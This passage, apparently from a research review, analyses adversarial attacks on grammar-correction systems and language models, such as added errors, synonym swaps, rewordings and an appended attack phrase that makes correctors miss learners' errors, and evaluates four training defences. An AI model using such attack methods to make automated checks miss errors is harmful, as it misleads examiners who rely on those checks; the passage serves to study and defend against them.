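Most of the damage in these studies seems to be new errors that the systems failed to correct. Someone who wants to hide errors would care more about whether the systems also stopped correcting the original errors.

Wang and Zheng's results show no sign that the systems corrected fewer of the old errors. The calculation above, which assumes that they corrected as many as before, matches the Transformer's scores to within a point. Wang and Zheng don't report precision and recall under attack, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

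The Transformer's recall in the 2023 study is better evidence. It fell from 43.9 to 37.8 when the attack added learner-like errors. If the scorer compared the output with the original sentences, recall covers only the old errors, and the system would have lost about one in seven of the corrections it used to make. The same attack lowered the recall of GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, from 52.3 to 48.0 when the prompt included examples. But if Tang and colleagues realigned the reference edits, these falls could come entirely from the new errors.

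Some of the loss may also come from the attack overwriting learners' errors. A corrector is often least certain at a word it might change, so an attack that targets uncertain words will tend to replace words that are already wrong. When "feeling" became "finger", the attack removed the learner's error, a missing plural. The system could no longer make the reference correction in any normal way, but this still counts as a lost correction. Synonyms lowered the Transformer's recall by a quarter, to 33.1, and this kind of overwriting could account for much of that drop.

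In any case, the effect is too small to help a candidate whose score depends on the number of edits. Assuming 2.6 reference edits per sentence, the Transformer makes about 0.16 fewer edits per sentence when it loses one in seven of its old corrections. But with one added error per sentence, it restored the right word 32.6% of the time, and each of these repairs counts as an edit. Per sentence, the candidate would avoid about 0.16 penalty points but receive about 0.33 new ones, and would also hand in a worse text.

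A direct test would compare how many of the original errors the system corrected before and after the attack, counting only those in words the attack left unchanged. Neither study reports this. Tests with context perturbations, which add no errors, come closer to such a test. Wang and colleagues reported in 2026 that correctors' performance often drops sharply after these slight changes.

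## Harmless rewording and extra sentences around an error

*RobustGEC* (2023) opens with an example of a T5-based system that corrects "I like play basketball" but makes a mistake after either of two harmless changes to the sentence. It misses the error in "He loves play basketball". In "I like play hockey", it corrects "play" but also changes "hockey" to "ice hockey".

The first rewording hides an error and the second causes an unwanted edit. Consistency measures count both as failures, but only the first would help someone who wanted errors to go uncorrected.

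### Writing the variants by hand

*RobustGEC* has 5,000 cases, half of them from the BEA-2019 development set and the rest from CoNLL-2014 and TEM-8. In 953 of the cases, the original sentence has no errors, so the system only has to keep leaving it unchanged.

Ten annotators with English degrees wrote the variants. After ERRANT marked the errors in a sentence, five of the annotators each changed something outside the marked parts. For example, "Now, all he has to do is turn the radio or TV" needs "on" after "turn". One variant replaces "he has" with "we have", and another adds "and play music" at the end. The average variant contains 1.29 such changes.

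Automatic rewording tends to break the benchmark's two rules, which forbid adding errors and altering the original ones. One synonym swap turned "I have a lot of friend" into "I have a lots of friend", which adds an error. A random deletion removed "yesterday" from "He will give a talk yesterday", where it was the only sign that "will give" was wrong. The researchers therefore rejected automatic rewording for the benchmark.

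Annotators had to reach 90% accuracy in a trial before they could start, and an experienced reviewer checked every variant. Two judges then inspected 300 variants and found that 97.3% added no errors and 99.3% left the original errors intact. Each case has five variants, so if the flaws are spread evenly, about one case in six contains at least one flawed variant. Even a perfect corrector could fail to correct those cases consistently, so the highest realistic CRS is nearer 85 than 100.

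BART's score of 43.5 was far below that. The annotators were not native speakers of English, but this seems to have made little difference. In a trial with 100 cases, BART scored 41.7 on variants by non-native speakers and 40.8 on variants by native speakers.

### Which changes matter most

Inserting or deleting words disrupted the systems' corrections more than replacing words did. GECToR correctly changed "Such people never bump up other people" to "bump into other people", but missed the error after an annotator inserted text elsewhere in the sentence. *RobustGEC* suggests that insertions and deletions are more disruptive because they often change the sentence's structure. The length of the change may also matter, since an insertion such as "and play music" adds three words, while many replacements swap one word for another. The paper doesn't compare changes of equal length.

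Changes close to an error also had more effect than distant ones. The researchers measured this by counting the words between the error and the change in variants that had only one of each. Nearby words often belong to the same phrase, as "loves" and "play" do in the opening example. Distant changes can still hide an error, however. The attack word "ink" does so even though it comes after the full stop, but Raina and colleagues had to search for a word that would do this.

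The third factor was how common the new word was. The researchers counted how often each replacement word occurred in CLang8, a set of 2.4 million sentence pairs they had used to train four of the five systems. Those four were clearly less consistent when the new word occurred fewer than ten times. The fifth, GPT-3.5, did not show this pattern. The researchers had not trained it on CLang8, so a word that is rare there may have been familiar to it.

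### Do the systems rely on word patterns?

*RobustGEC* takes the result for rare words as a sign that correctors may rely on spurious patterns instead of grammar. A spurious pattern is a combination of words that happened to appear with a correction in the training data. For instance, a system might learn to change "like play" to "like playing" without learning that "love" and "enjoy" can take the same form.

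This is plausible, but the evidence has two weaknesses. One is that P-CRS counts any difference in the corrections, so a system that corrected the original error every time but also made an unwanted edit to the rare word would score as low as one that missed the error. The two faults have different causes, and only a missed error suggests that the system never learned the rule.

The other weakness is that a system can detect an error and still leave it uncorrected. "He loves play basketball" can be corrected with either "playing" or "to play". Suppose that, after writing "He loves", a decoder gives "play" a probability of 0.40, "playing" 0.35 and "to" 0.25. The two corrections total 0.60, but "play" is still the most likely single token, so the decoder may copy the error. If a different context moved just 0.03 from "play" to "playing", "playing" would become the most likely token. These invented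 figures show how a harmless change to the text can reverse a close decision without changing what the system has learned about grammar. In line with this, the systems were most consistent on TEM-8, whose exam errors have definite corrections.

A better test would put many common and rare verbs before the same error and check only whether the system corrected that error. Until somebody does this, it is safer to conclude that trained correctors depend on familiar vocabulary than that they don't understand grammar.

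### What choosing the worst variant would gain

Nobody chose the variants in *RobustGEC* for their effect on a corrector, so they are not attacks in the strict sense. An attacker would try several versions and keep the one that worked best.

The nearest thing to this in the published results is the F0.5 on the worst variant of each case. The table converts BART's precision and recall into numbers of edits:

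| BART, per 100 reference edits | Original | Worst variants | Best variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edits | 37.9 | 31.4 | 42.3 |
| Unwanted edits | 31.0 | 56.4 | 22.4 |
| All edits | 68.9 | 87.9 | 64.7 |
| F0.5 | 50.5 | 34.8 | 59.0 |

On the worst variants, BART misses about one in six of the errors it used to correct, and its F0.5 falls by almost 16 points. But it also makes so many unwanted edits that its total number of edits rises by 28%. The increase is between 26% and 31% for all five systems. A candidate graded by edit count would therefore get a worse grade by submitting these variants, and a slightly better one by submitting the variants that give BART its highest F0.5.

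A candidate trying to cheat would choose the version that gets the fewest corrections, but *RobustGEC* doesn't report results for that choice. CRS shows that the possible gain is limited, because BART makes the same corrections in every version in 43.5% of cases. In the other 56.5%, at least one version gets different corrections, though not always fewer. The scheme is also impractical, because a candidate who could use a corrector during the exam could copy its corrections.

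### Adding whole sentences

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested larger changes to the context by having GPT-4 add fluent sentences before and after each test text, without changing the text itself. The extended TEM-8 inputs average 4.8 sentences and 90 tokens, whereas the original texts average about 31 words. The table shows the results for GECToR, with the last column calculated from precision and recall.

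| GECToR on TEM-8 | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Unwanted edits per 100 reference edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.4 | 38.7 | 55.6 | 23 |
| Reworded | 58.6 | 38.3 | 53.0 | 27 |
| Sentences added | 38.4 | 33.6 | 37.3 | 54 |
| Reworded, with sentences added | 39.5 | 34.4 | 38.3 | 53 |

Rewording lowered GECToR's F0.5 by 2.6 points and hardly changed its recall. Adding sentences lowered F0.5 by 18.3 points, mostly because GECToR made more unwanted edits. These extra edits alone would have lowered F0.5 to about 41, while the extra missed errors alone would have lowered it to about 51.

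Wang and colleagues conclude that long-range changes in context are the main source of the system's weakness. However, longer text offers more places for an unwanted edit. GECToR made 2.3 times as many unwanted edits in text that was almost three times as long, so its rate per word did not rise. Its F0.5 would have dropped even if the new sentences had not affected how it treated the old ones.

Some of the edits in the added sentences may also have been right. Wang and colleagues used ERRANT to check that these sentences were free of errors, but ERRANT only finds differences between two texts. Because the added sentences are identical in the faulty input and its correction, ERRANT would find nothing even if they contained mistakes. The problem is probably small, since the researchers also inspected a sample by hand and GPT-4's English is usually grammatical.

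The fall in recall is better evidence that context affects correction. GECToR made 13% fewer correct edits when other sentences surrounded the same error, while the four-word attack phrase cut Gramformer's recall by 30%. This comparison is rough because the systems and test sets differ, but the total number of edits clearly changed in opposite directions, falling by about 29% with the attack phrase and rising by about 41% with the added sentences.

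### Context length and language models

Irrelevant changes also affect language models' corrections. One sentence that Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, begins "The key to comfort a person" and ends "instead of look for common ground". GPT-4o correctly changed the ending to "instead look for common ground". When they added "sad" before "person", 17 words away from the error, GPT-4o changed the ending to "instead of looking for common ground", which is wrong in this sentence.

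They also tested Qwen3-8B with one to ten extra sentences on each side of the error. F0.5 fell as the context grew. The drop is again partly arithmetic. Suppose a model makes one correct edit in the faulty sentence and one unwanted edit in every ten clean sentences. Its precision is 83% with two clean sentences around the error and 33% with twenty, even though it handles each sentence the same way.

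The same caution applies to results in Chinese. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on paragraphs of professional writing averaging 466 characters and found that precision dropped as the input became cleaner. Models do make needless changes to good text, but precision would fall even if they made them at a constant rate, because cleaner text has fewer errors to correct.

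Longer inputs can also reduce the number of edits, as Karpo and Chernodub found when Gemini 3.1-Pro corrected longer lists of learner sentences in one request. The effect was stronger for Qwen3-8B, which left 43.8% of sentences unchanged when it received one at a time and 80.7% when it received 120. Only about a third of the BEA-2019 sentences in *RobustGEC* are free of errors. If that also holds for the full development set, Qwen3-8B left at least seven in ten faulty sentences unchanged in the lists of 120.

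The two studies are compatible because they scored different things. Wang and colleagues added error-free sentences, on which the model could only lose points. Karpo and Chernodub added sentences that also contained errors, and scored the corrections to all of them. In their tests, precision generally rose and recall fell as the list of sentences got longer. For the three strongest models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, the two trends nearly cancelled out in F0.5, which was highest at around 15 sentences.

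Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a model has limited attention to divide among the sentences, so it concentrates on the most obvious errors, but they didn't test this explanation. Extra clean sentences mostly don't cause models to miss errors the way long lists do.

The content of the surrounding text may matter as well as its length. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2023) tested how well two older language model families, GPT-2 and OPT, could tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. The models did better after acceptable sentences with a matching structure and worse after unacceptable ones, and longer contexts strengthened both effects. If correctors behave similarly, a learner who repeats a mistake throughout an essay could be less likely to have it corrected. This is a guess, because the models judged sentences rather than correcting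 them.

### How the prompt changes the corrections

A prompted model's instructions are also part of its context, and they can have a larger effect than the changes to learners' text described so far. Karpo and Chernodub compared their simplest prompt with one that demanded minimal edits. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the BEA-2019 development set, the stricter prompt raised precision from 57.6 to 70.2 and cut recall from 51.1 to 30.7. F0.5 barely changed, from 56.2 to 55.8, but the precision and recall figures imply that the model made only half as many edits. If candidates received a penalty point for each edit, the stricter prompt would halve the average penalty.

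A prompt that suits one model can also make another correct far fewer errors. Karpo and Chernodub refined their prompt separately for several models and then tried each version on the others. The version for Gemini 3-Flash gave that model its best F0.5, 59.0. With the same version, Qwen3-8B's recall was 6.8, down from 30.2 before this refinement, while its precision barely changed, from 61.2 to 61.5. A very successful concealment attack would have a similar effect, but here the learners' text was the same.

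Part of that collapse may come from the size of the requests, since each held 15 sentences with the Gemini prompt but only five with the earlier one. But Qwen3-8B had a recall of 18.0 with the prompt refined for GPT-4.1-mini and 21.1 with the one refined for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both also with 15 sentences per request. The wording of the Gemini prompt must therefore account for much of the loss.

Less extreme differences in wording also affect scores. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) ran gemma-2-9b-it, a small model from 2024, with ten different prompts. Its F0.5 on the BEA-2019 development set averaged 43.9, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Some of this variation comes from the format of the answers, because a scorer may count any comment the model adds to the corrected sentence as an edit.

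To reduce the variation, Goto and colleagues had the model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the edits that appeared in at least a set number of the eight corrections. This voting raised the average to 50.7 and lowered the standard deviation to 1.2. On CWEB-G, a test set with few errors, the average rose from 27.7 to 36.2, but the standard deviation fell only from 3.3 to 2.9. Voting also removes some correct edits. With the researchers' main prompt, it lowered recall on CWEB-G from 63.9 to 52.1, so an examiner who used it would get steadier scores but miss more of the learners' errors.

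## Training systems to withstand altered text

Retraining changes the correction system itself, whereas detectors screen the texts that go into it and voting combines several of its answers. Four retraining methods have published results for grammar correction. Two, from 2020 and 2023, focus on added errors, and the other two, from 2023 and 2026, focus on changes in the context.

A retrained system can get a higher F0.5 on altered text by making corrections that the alteration used to prevent, or by making fewer edits of every kind, which raises its precision. An examiner who counts edits would want the first change but could be worse off with the second. Dividing recall by precision helps to distinguish them because it gives the number of edits the system makes per reference edit. For example, a system with a recall of 40 and a precision of 50 makes 80 edits per 100 reference edits.

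### Adversarial training

Wang and Zheng used their attack to produce training material for the system it targets. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a Transformer on 635,582 faulty sentences from the BEA-2019 training data, each paired with its correction.
2. Attack 1.2 million correct sentences from a news archive, replacing up to six words in each where the system is least certain.
3. Train the system to turn the attacked sentences back into the originals.
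4. Train it on the BEA-2019 pairs again, so that it finishes with real learners' errors.
5. If more robustness is needed, attack the BEA-2019 sentences at the system's current weak spots, train it on the results, and repeat.

The first four steps improved the system on ordinary text. The table compares its results on CoNLL-2014 with those of versions given the same amount of extra training on other artificial errors. The last column is calculated from precision and recall.

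| Extra training sentences | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Edits per 100 reference edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.3 | 49.1 | 70 |
| Random noise | 62.7 | 33.4 | 53.3 | 53 |
| Machine-written errors | 62.5 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55 |
| Attacked sentences | 62.9 | 39.9 | 56.4 | 63 |

All three kinds of extra training raised precision by more than nine points, but only training on attacked sentences also raised recall. Random noise and machine-written errors lowered recall, so part of their benefit came from the system making fewer corrections.

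Wang and Zheng also tried attacking random words instead of weak spots. F0.5 still reached 55.0, so most of the improvement came from training on plausible mistakes, wherever they occurred. But recall was only 37.7, barely above the plain Transformer's, so targeting weak spots accounts for nearly all of the extra errors corrected.

The fifth step is adversarial training in the narrower sense. In each round, the attack produces a new version of every training sentence, and the system trains on these for three passes. Subtracting the reported drops from the original scores gives F0.5 under attack:

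| System | F0.5, original text | F0.5, one added error | F0.5, three added errors | Single added errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rounds | 56.4 | 42.4 | 29.7 | 26.5% |
| After one round | 54.0 | 40.2 | 27.5 | 36.0% |
| After three rounds | 52.0 | 39.9 | 25.8 | 39.5% |
| Copying model, no defence | 59.5 | 43.4 | 31.7 | 16.7% |

Three rounds of training reduced the drop caused by a single added error from 14.0 points to 12.1, and the system corrected 1.5 times as many added errors as before. Yet its score under attack fell from 42.4 to 39.9, because it had lost 4.4 points on ordinary text. The undefended copying model still scored higher than all three versions, despite its larger drop. In their introduction, Wang and Zheng write that the extra robustness lowers performance by less than 2.4%, which matches the 2.4 points lost in the first round rather than the 4.4 lost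 after three.

If the system repairs more of the added errors and still scores lower, it must be doing worse on the rest of the text. Wang and Zheng report only F0.5 for these rounds, so the loss could be in precision or recall. Precision seems more likely, since every sentence in the extra rounds contains errors, which gives the system little practice at leaving correct text unchanged. It would then be making more unnecessary corrections rather than missing more errors.

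The gains also differ between word classes. These are the shares of added errors that the system corrected when each sentence had three:

| Word class | Before any rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 25.9% | 36.4% |
| Adjectives | 27.0% | 36.0% |
| Adverbs | 22.3% | 33.3% |
| Verbs | 28.8% | 30.3% |
| Prepositions | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Pronouns | 31.8% | 29.4% |

Nearly all the improvement was in nouns, adjectives and adverbs, where the attack often makes changes that aren't clear errors. A system that trains on thousands of examples can learn which changes the attack tends to make, even if no grammar rule requires reversing them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with this particular attack. The pattern is less clear with a single added error, where prepositions also improved, from 13.3% to 29.3%, but verbs again did not.

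### Cycle self-augmenting

Tang and colleagues object that adversarial training needs many examples of each kind of attack, and developers can't prepare examples of attacks they haven't foreseen. Their alternative, cycle self-augmenting, uses only the ordinary training data.

The system first corrects all its training sentences. Wherever its output differs from the reference, the method creates a new training pair, with that output as the input and the reference as the target. For example, one learner wrote "I was very frethend", which the Transformer changed to "I was very free". The new pair teaches it to change "free" to "frightened". The system trains on all such pairs, then on a small set of high-quality corrections, and repeats the cycle.

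After two cycles, the method moves to a second stage and keeps only the pairs that the system got wrong in several consecutive cycles. Tang and colleagues call these regularization data and expect them to stop the system from fitting the easy examples too closely. Training ends after five cycles, or earlier if scores stop improving.

The system's output must match the reference word for word, so a good alternative correction counts as a failure. By this standard, the Transformer failed on 506,572 of 625,467 pairs in the first cycle and 263,993 in the second. Some of these failures make dubious training examples. In one, a reader could not tell from "I was very free" that the writer meant "frightened". In another, the system kept producing a correct sentence about the Hiroshima Carp baseball team, but the reference had "lose" instead of "lost" and lacked an article.

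The table gives results on CoNLL-2014 before and after retraining. BERT-fuse is a Transformer that also receives the output of BERT, a general-purpose language model. The last three systems are versions of GECToR built on different language models. The attacked scores are averages over the four attacks from 2023.

| System | F0.5, original text | F0.5, attacked text | Attacked words restored, one per sentence |
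|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 61.8 → 64.3 | 34.9 → 38.8 | 32.6% → 37.7% |
| BERT-fuse | 62.6 → 64.4 | 34.1 → 39.0 | 33.6% → 36.0% |
| BART | 62.6 → 63.9 | 35.0 → 40.1 | 38.2% → 38.5% |
| GECToR (BERT) | 63.0 → 62.3 | 37.4 → 38.0 | 33.4% → 33.3% |
| GECToR (RoBERTa) | 62.9 → 62.4 | 39.0 → 39.5 | 36.9% → 36.9% |
| GECToR (XLNet) | 65.3 → 64.8 | 40.1 → 40.1 | 35.5% → 36.3% |

Unlike the extra rounds of adversarial training, this method improved the sequence-to-sequence systems on both ordinary and attacked text. In a direct comparison on the Transformer, it also did better than adversarial training against attacks using synonyms, antonyms and back-translation. The two methods did about equally well against learner-like errors, the only kind of attack included in the adversarial training.

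BART's results are the most relevant to concealment. After retraining, its F0.5 under attack rose by 5.1 points, but it restored hardly any more of the attacked words. Its recall on attacked text rose from 38.8 to 46.0, close to its recall of 46.7 on the original text. Taken at face value, this means that the retrained BART kept correcting the learners' own errors when there were new ones nearby.

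That reading calls for caution for two reasons. First, the attacks sometimes supply a reference correction themselves, which can inflate recall. Before any retraining, the XLNet version of GECToR had a recall of 40.1 on the original text and 46.6 under attack, even though an attack should not make a system better at finding errors. Second, the attacks target the weaknesses of a particular system, so a retrained BART would have an easier test if it faced sentences designed for BART before retraining.

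On ordinary CoNLL-2014 text, the method raised the number of edits per 100 reference edits from about 65 to 66 for BART and from 64 to 71 for the Transformer. On FCE, which consists of exam answers, it made BART more cautious. BART made about 22% fewer edits there, and its recall fell from 40.3 to 34.4, but its precision rose from 59.6 to 65.2, so F0.5 still improved by about a point. If an examiner deducted marks for each edit, the average penalty would fall by more than a fifth even if no candidate had altered their text to cheat.

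### Why edit-tagging systems gain so little

Tang and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak results with GECToR. First, its mistakes are less informative because it stays close to the learner's wording. For instance, it correctly changed "frethend" to "frightened", where the Transformer wrote "free". Second, it chooses from a fixed list of labels, and retraining can't add corrections to that list. Third, its developers had already tuned the released versions so carefully that further training tends to make them worse.

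Their figures for separate error types on the BEA-2019 development set suggest a simpler reason: the Transformer was largely learning to correct missing punctuation, which GECToR could already handle. After two cycles, the Transformer's recall rose from 25.5 to 56.5 for punctuation errors and from 30.2 to 51.4 for missing words and marks. Its other gains were much smaller, such as from 33.0 to 40.4 for verb tense. The BERT version of GECToR already had a recall of 55.6 for punctuation, which fell to 51.6 with retraining.

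It is also unclear how much the choice of training pairs matters. Tang and colleagues separately took a Transformer that had seen only artificial errors and trained it on pairs that the system had failed in every cycle. It reached an F0.5 of 62.7 on the original text and 38.9 on the attacked text. When they reversed the pairs, training the system to turn the reference into the learner's faulty sentence, the scores were 62.5 and 38.6. They explain this by saying that many of these learner sentences were already grammatical and that reversing the pairs made up for bad references. But since the reversed pairs worked almost as well, the benefit is unlikely to come from learning those particular corrections.

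The second stage also seems to add little. Leaving all the regularization data out of the final cycle lowered F0.5 under attack from 41.6 to 40.7 and raised it on the original text from 62.9 to 63.4. For the Transformer, repeating the first stage with the learners' original sentences as inputs did slightly better than the full method, with an F0.5 of 64.6 on the original text and 39.7 under attack.

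A control experiment indicates that extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the Transformer trained for just as long on all the ordinary data, its score on learner-like errors rose only from 36.7 to 37.4 after one cycle, compared with 42.2 for cycle self-augmenting. However, the control also lost more than five points on the original text. It mixed the high-quality corrections with the other data, while cycle self-augmenting ended each cycle by training on them. A control that also ended with the high-quality corrections would be fairer and might close some of the gap.

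### Training for consistent predictions

*RobustGEC* (2023) introduces context perturbation robust training (CPR), which is meant to make a system's corrections independent of the surrounding words. CPR gives the system a sentence and a harmless rewording of it, and penalises the system if its predictions differ on the words both versions share.

In "I like play basketball" and "He loves play basketball", the common words are "play" and "basketball". At each of these, GECToR assigns a probability to every label. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, p, is from another, q:

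D(p‖q) = Σ p_i × log(p_i / q_i)

The result depends on which set comes first, so the method averages both directions:

L_KL = ½ × [D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)]

It adds this up over the unchanged words and combines it with the ordinary training objective:

L = L_NLL + α × L_KL

L_NLL is low when the system gives high probability to the right corrections in both versions, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers used α = 1. Higher values made the system more consistent but worse at correcting.

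In an invented example, if GECToR gives "play" a 60% chance of needing a change in the first sentence and a 30% chance in the second, with the remaining probability on "keep", the penalty is about 0.19. The penalty disappears if the second figure rises to 60%. It also disappears if the first falls to 30%, in which case GECToR misses the error in both sentences, so only the ordinary objective steers training towards the right answer.

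CPR needs pairs of sentences with matching errors. The researchers used human-written variants from their own benchmark, and the extra training took about 20 minutes on eight graphics processors. They report using 3,000 cases for training, 500 for development and 2,500 for testing. These add up to 6,000, which is 1,000 more than the benchmark contains. This is probably a misprint, but any overlap between the training and test cases would inflate the results.

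The table compares CPR with two weaker versions of itself and with a control that has no further training, only a stronger bias towards the "keep" label.

| GECToR version | Precision | Recall | CRS | Recall, worst variants | Edits per 100 reference edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.5 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 27.8 | 61 |
| CPR | 60.9 | 27.1 | 61.7 | 22.1 | 44 |
| CPR without the KL penalty | 57.5 | 29.8 | 50.9 | 22.6 | 52 |
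| CPR with machine-made variants | 60.7 | 26.4 | 55.9 | 22.3 | 43 |
| Stronger "keep" bias | 61.1 | 27.9 | 51.3 | 23.9 | 46 |

CPR raised CRS, the share of cases with the same corrections in every variant, by 15.1 points. The control made almost as few edits as CPR and gained 4.7 points, so making fewer edits could alone explain about a third of the improvement. The rest must come from the training, mostly from the KL penalty, because training on the variants without the penalty raised CRS by only 4.3 points. Using variants made by random insertions, deletions and substitutions raised CRS by 9.3 points and is a cheaper option for developers with no annotators.

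The extra consistency didn't lead GECToR to correct more errors. CPR lowered recall by 6.3 points on the original sentences and by 5.7 on the worst variants. Before the training, GECToR lost 17% of its correct edits when the original sentences were replaced with the worst variants, and afterwards it lost 18%. The control kept more correct edits on the worst variants than CPR did. The gap in F0.5 between the best and worst variants widened from 23.5 points to 24.3.

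Individual cases can still improve. Before the training, GECToR missed the error in "bump up other people" when "because they are very careful" was added to the sentence. After the training, it changed the phrase to "bump into other people" despite the addition. But for each correction the training restored, it must have lost others.

When grades depend on edit counts, CPR's side effect matters about as much as a successful attack. CPR reduced GECToR's edits on unaltered text by 27%, while the four-word attack phrase reduced Gramformer's by about 29%. An examiner who adopted CPR would flag fewer false errors in honest candidates' work, since it removed 38% of GECToR's unwanted edits, but would also miss more real errors, since it removed 19% of the correct ones.

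*RobustGEC* tested CPR only on GECToR. In 2026, Wang and colleagues applied it to GECToR, T5 and Qwen3-8B, using three test sets with reworded sentences and extra context. F0.5 rose in eight of the nine combinations of system and test set, but never by more than two points. It fell from 22.1 to 18.5 for GECToR on the altered CoNLL-2014 text.

### CoCoGEC

Wang and colleagues developed their own method, CoCoGEC, which trains a system on copies of faulty sentences in new contexts. They call these copies counterfactuals. One training sentence reads "American popular music, along with its many variants, are selled to a demand audience." The method makes variants of it in four steps:

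1. A program divides the sentence into phrases and sets aside any that contain errors. A language model then fills in a blank in place of one of the remaining phrases, or leaves it empty. The corrected sentence gets the same change.
2. A language model writes a few fluent sentences to go before and after the variant. These are the same in the faulty and the corrected text.
3. ERRANT extracts the edits between the two texts, and the method discards the variant if it finds any edit that was not in the original pair.
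4. The method ranks the remaining variants and keeps the top 30%.

ERRANT can't detect a mistake that appears in both texts, so Wang and colleagues add other checks. In one, they run a separate correction system on the corrected text and reject the variant if the system proposes further changes.

The ranking uses a score based on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

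score(c) = log P(t | c) − log P(t)

Here c is the variant and t is the original corrected sentence. The first term is the average log-probability that a grammar corrector assigns to t given c as input, and the second is the average log-probability that GPT-2 assigns to t without any context. A variant that inserts "generally" into the sentence about music scores well because the original correction still fits, while one that replaces the subject with "Consumer products" scores badly.

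Wang and colleagues describe the selected variants as the most challenging ones, but the formula doesn't support this. The second term is the same for every variant of a sentence, so only the first affects their ranking, and it is higher for variants that lead the corrector more easily to the right answer. Suppose log P(t) is −4.0, and two variants have first terms of −0.5 and −1.5. They score 3.5 and 2.5, so the easier one ranks higher. The score reflects difficulty only when comparing different sentences, since it favours those whose corrections have a low probability under GPT-2.

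Selecting variants seems to help, whatever the reason. On the altered TEM-8 text, GECToR's F0.5 was 46.8 after training on the top 30% of variants and 41.3 after training on all of them. A random 30% would have been a useful comparison.

### What CoCoGEC gains and loses

The test texts contain both rewordings and added sentences. The last column of the table comes from the published precision and recall.

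| System | Test set (altered) | F0.5 | Recall | Change in number of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | BEA-2019 | 28.3 → 38.2 | 37.3 → 46.1 | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | CoNLL-2014 | 22.5 → 33.8 | 23.7 → 25.6 | −35% |
| Qwen3-8B | TEM-8 | 33.3 → 54.1 | 46.4 → 48.5 | −42% |
| T5 | BEA-2019 | 28.9 → 32.6 | 38.2 → 31.5 | −32% |
| T5 | CoNLL-2014 | 24.0 → 26.4 | 25.8 → 22.4 | −26% |
| T5 | TEM-8 | 25.2 → 33.5 | 38.4 → 35.0 | −36% |
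| GECToR | BEA-2019 | 26.4 → 30.1 | 24.5 → 11.3 | −76% |
| GECToR | CoNLL-2014 | 22.1 → 25.3 | 21.3 → 12.2 | −63% |
| GECToR | TEM-8 | 38.4 → 46.8 | 34.3 → 31.8 | −31% |

F0.5 rose in every row, by 9.9, 11.3 and 20.8 points for Qwen3-8B. This is the best result of the four methods, because Qwen3-8B corrected more errors while making fewer unwanted edits. Before the training, it wrote "instead of looking for common ground" where the sentence needed "instead look", both with and without the distracting word "sad". Afterwards, it got both versions right. Its earlier answers were already consistent, so the training had taught it a correction and not just consistency.

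Part of the gain may come simply from training on corrections. Qwen3-8B's starting scores lie between those of the 4-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models in its family, which Wang and colleagues seem to have prompted without further training. If Qwen3-8B also started without any correction training, almost any sensible training should have helped. But the choice of method also mattered, because the best of the three rival methods raised the model's F0.5 on TEM-8 only to 38.3.

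The trained Qwen3-8B also beat GPT-4o on the altered TEM-8 text, with an F0.5 of 54.1 against 48.6. But GPT-4o corrected 66% of the errors without special training, while Qwen3-8B corrected less than half. Someone who needs a system that still catches errors in altered text might well choose GPT-4o.

T5 and GECToR became more cautious on all three sets. The change was most extreme for GECToR on BEA-2019, where it made 91 edits per 100 reference edits before the training and 22 after. It missed more than half of the errors it had previously corrected, yet its F0.5 rose by 3.7 points because precision almost doubled, from 26.9 to 51.6. In a Chinese test, precision also rose, from 32.3 to 43.5, while recall fell from 20.2 to 16.1.

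On ordinary text, the same training raised GECToR's recall from 38.8 to 42.1 on the BEA-2019 development set and from 40.9 to 54.6 on CoNLL-2014. But when the BEA-2019 text was altered, GECToR lost about 37% of its recall before this training and about 73% after it. The two percentages come from different selections of sentences, so they are only roughly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore. Measured by the errors it corrects, GECToR became less robust on this set.

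Results for the separate kinds of change on TEM-8 help to explain this:

| TEM-8 text | GECToR's recall before | GECToR's recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.7 | 45.2 |
| Reworded | 38.3 | 46.5 |
| Sentences added | 33.6 | 32.5 |
| Both | 34.4 | 31.8 |

The training helped GECToR correct reworded sentences, but not sentences surrounded by other sentences. A likely reason is that the sentences added for training contained no errors. GECToR could learn from them that most of a long text needs no correction. That is true of these test sets and raises precision on them, but in learners' essays most sentences may contain an error. An examiner could avoid the problem by running GECToR on one sentence at a time.

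The consistency scores are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report two different CRS values on the same test set, 16.98 and 12.45, for GECToR after CoCoGEC training. They also report identical CRS and P-CRS figures for GECToR and Qwen3-8B after CPR training, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. At least some of these numbers were probably copied incorrectly.

### Attack phrases remain untested

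As of December 2026, no study seems to have tested any of these methods against an appended phrase such as "ink". In 2022, Raina and colleagues focused on detection and left other defences to future work.

The results above give only indirect hints about how to defend against an added phrase. Adversarial training and cycle self-augmenting both teach a system to make corrections, but neither trains it on sentences with strange words after the full stop. Developers could easily adapt CPR to do this by pairing each sentence with a copy that has the phrase at the end. The KL penalty would then discourage the system from correcting "have" in only one of them. This would require no new annotations, because the phrase doesn't affect the reference edits.

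CoCoGEC is the only one of the four that regularly adds text after the learner's sentence. This could help if Raina and colleagues are right that the phrase works because such text is unfamiliar to the system. But if GECToR learns to make fewer corrections whenever its input has several sentences, a single word after a full stop might have the same effect and leave even more errors uncorrected.

A fair test should include a search for a new attack phrase after retraining, since an attacker could also search again. It should also compare the retrained system under attack with the original system on ordinary text. Suppose a system makes 100 edits on a set of essays, but only 71 when the writers use an attack phrase. After retraining, it makes 73 edits without the phrase and 71 with it. The phrase now prevents only two edits, so cheats have almost no advantage over honest candidates. But the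 system finds no more errors in the cheats' essays than it did before, and it now misses errors it used to correct in everyone else's.

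## Which systems and test sets lose most

It is safest to compare systems within a single study. The largest comparison under attack dates from 2023 and uses added errors.

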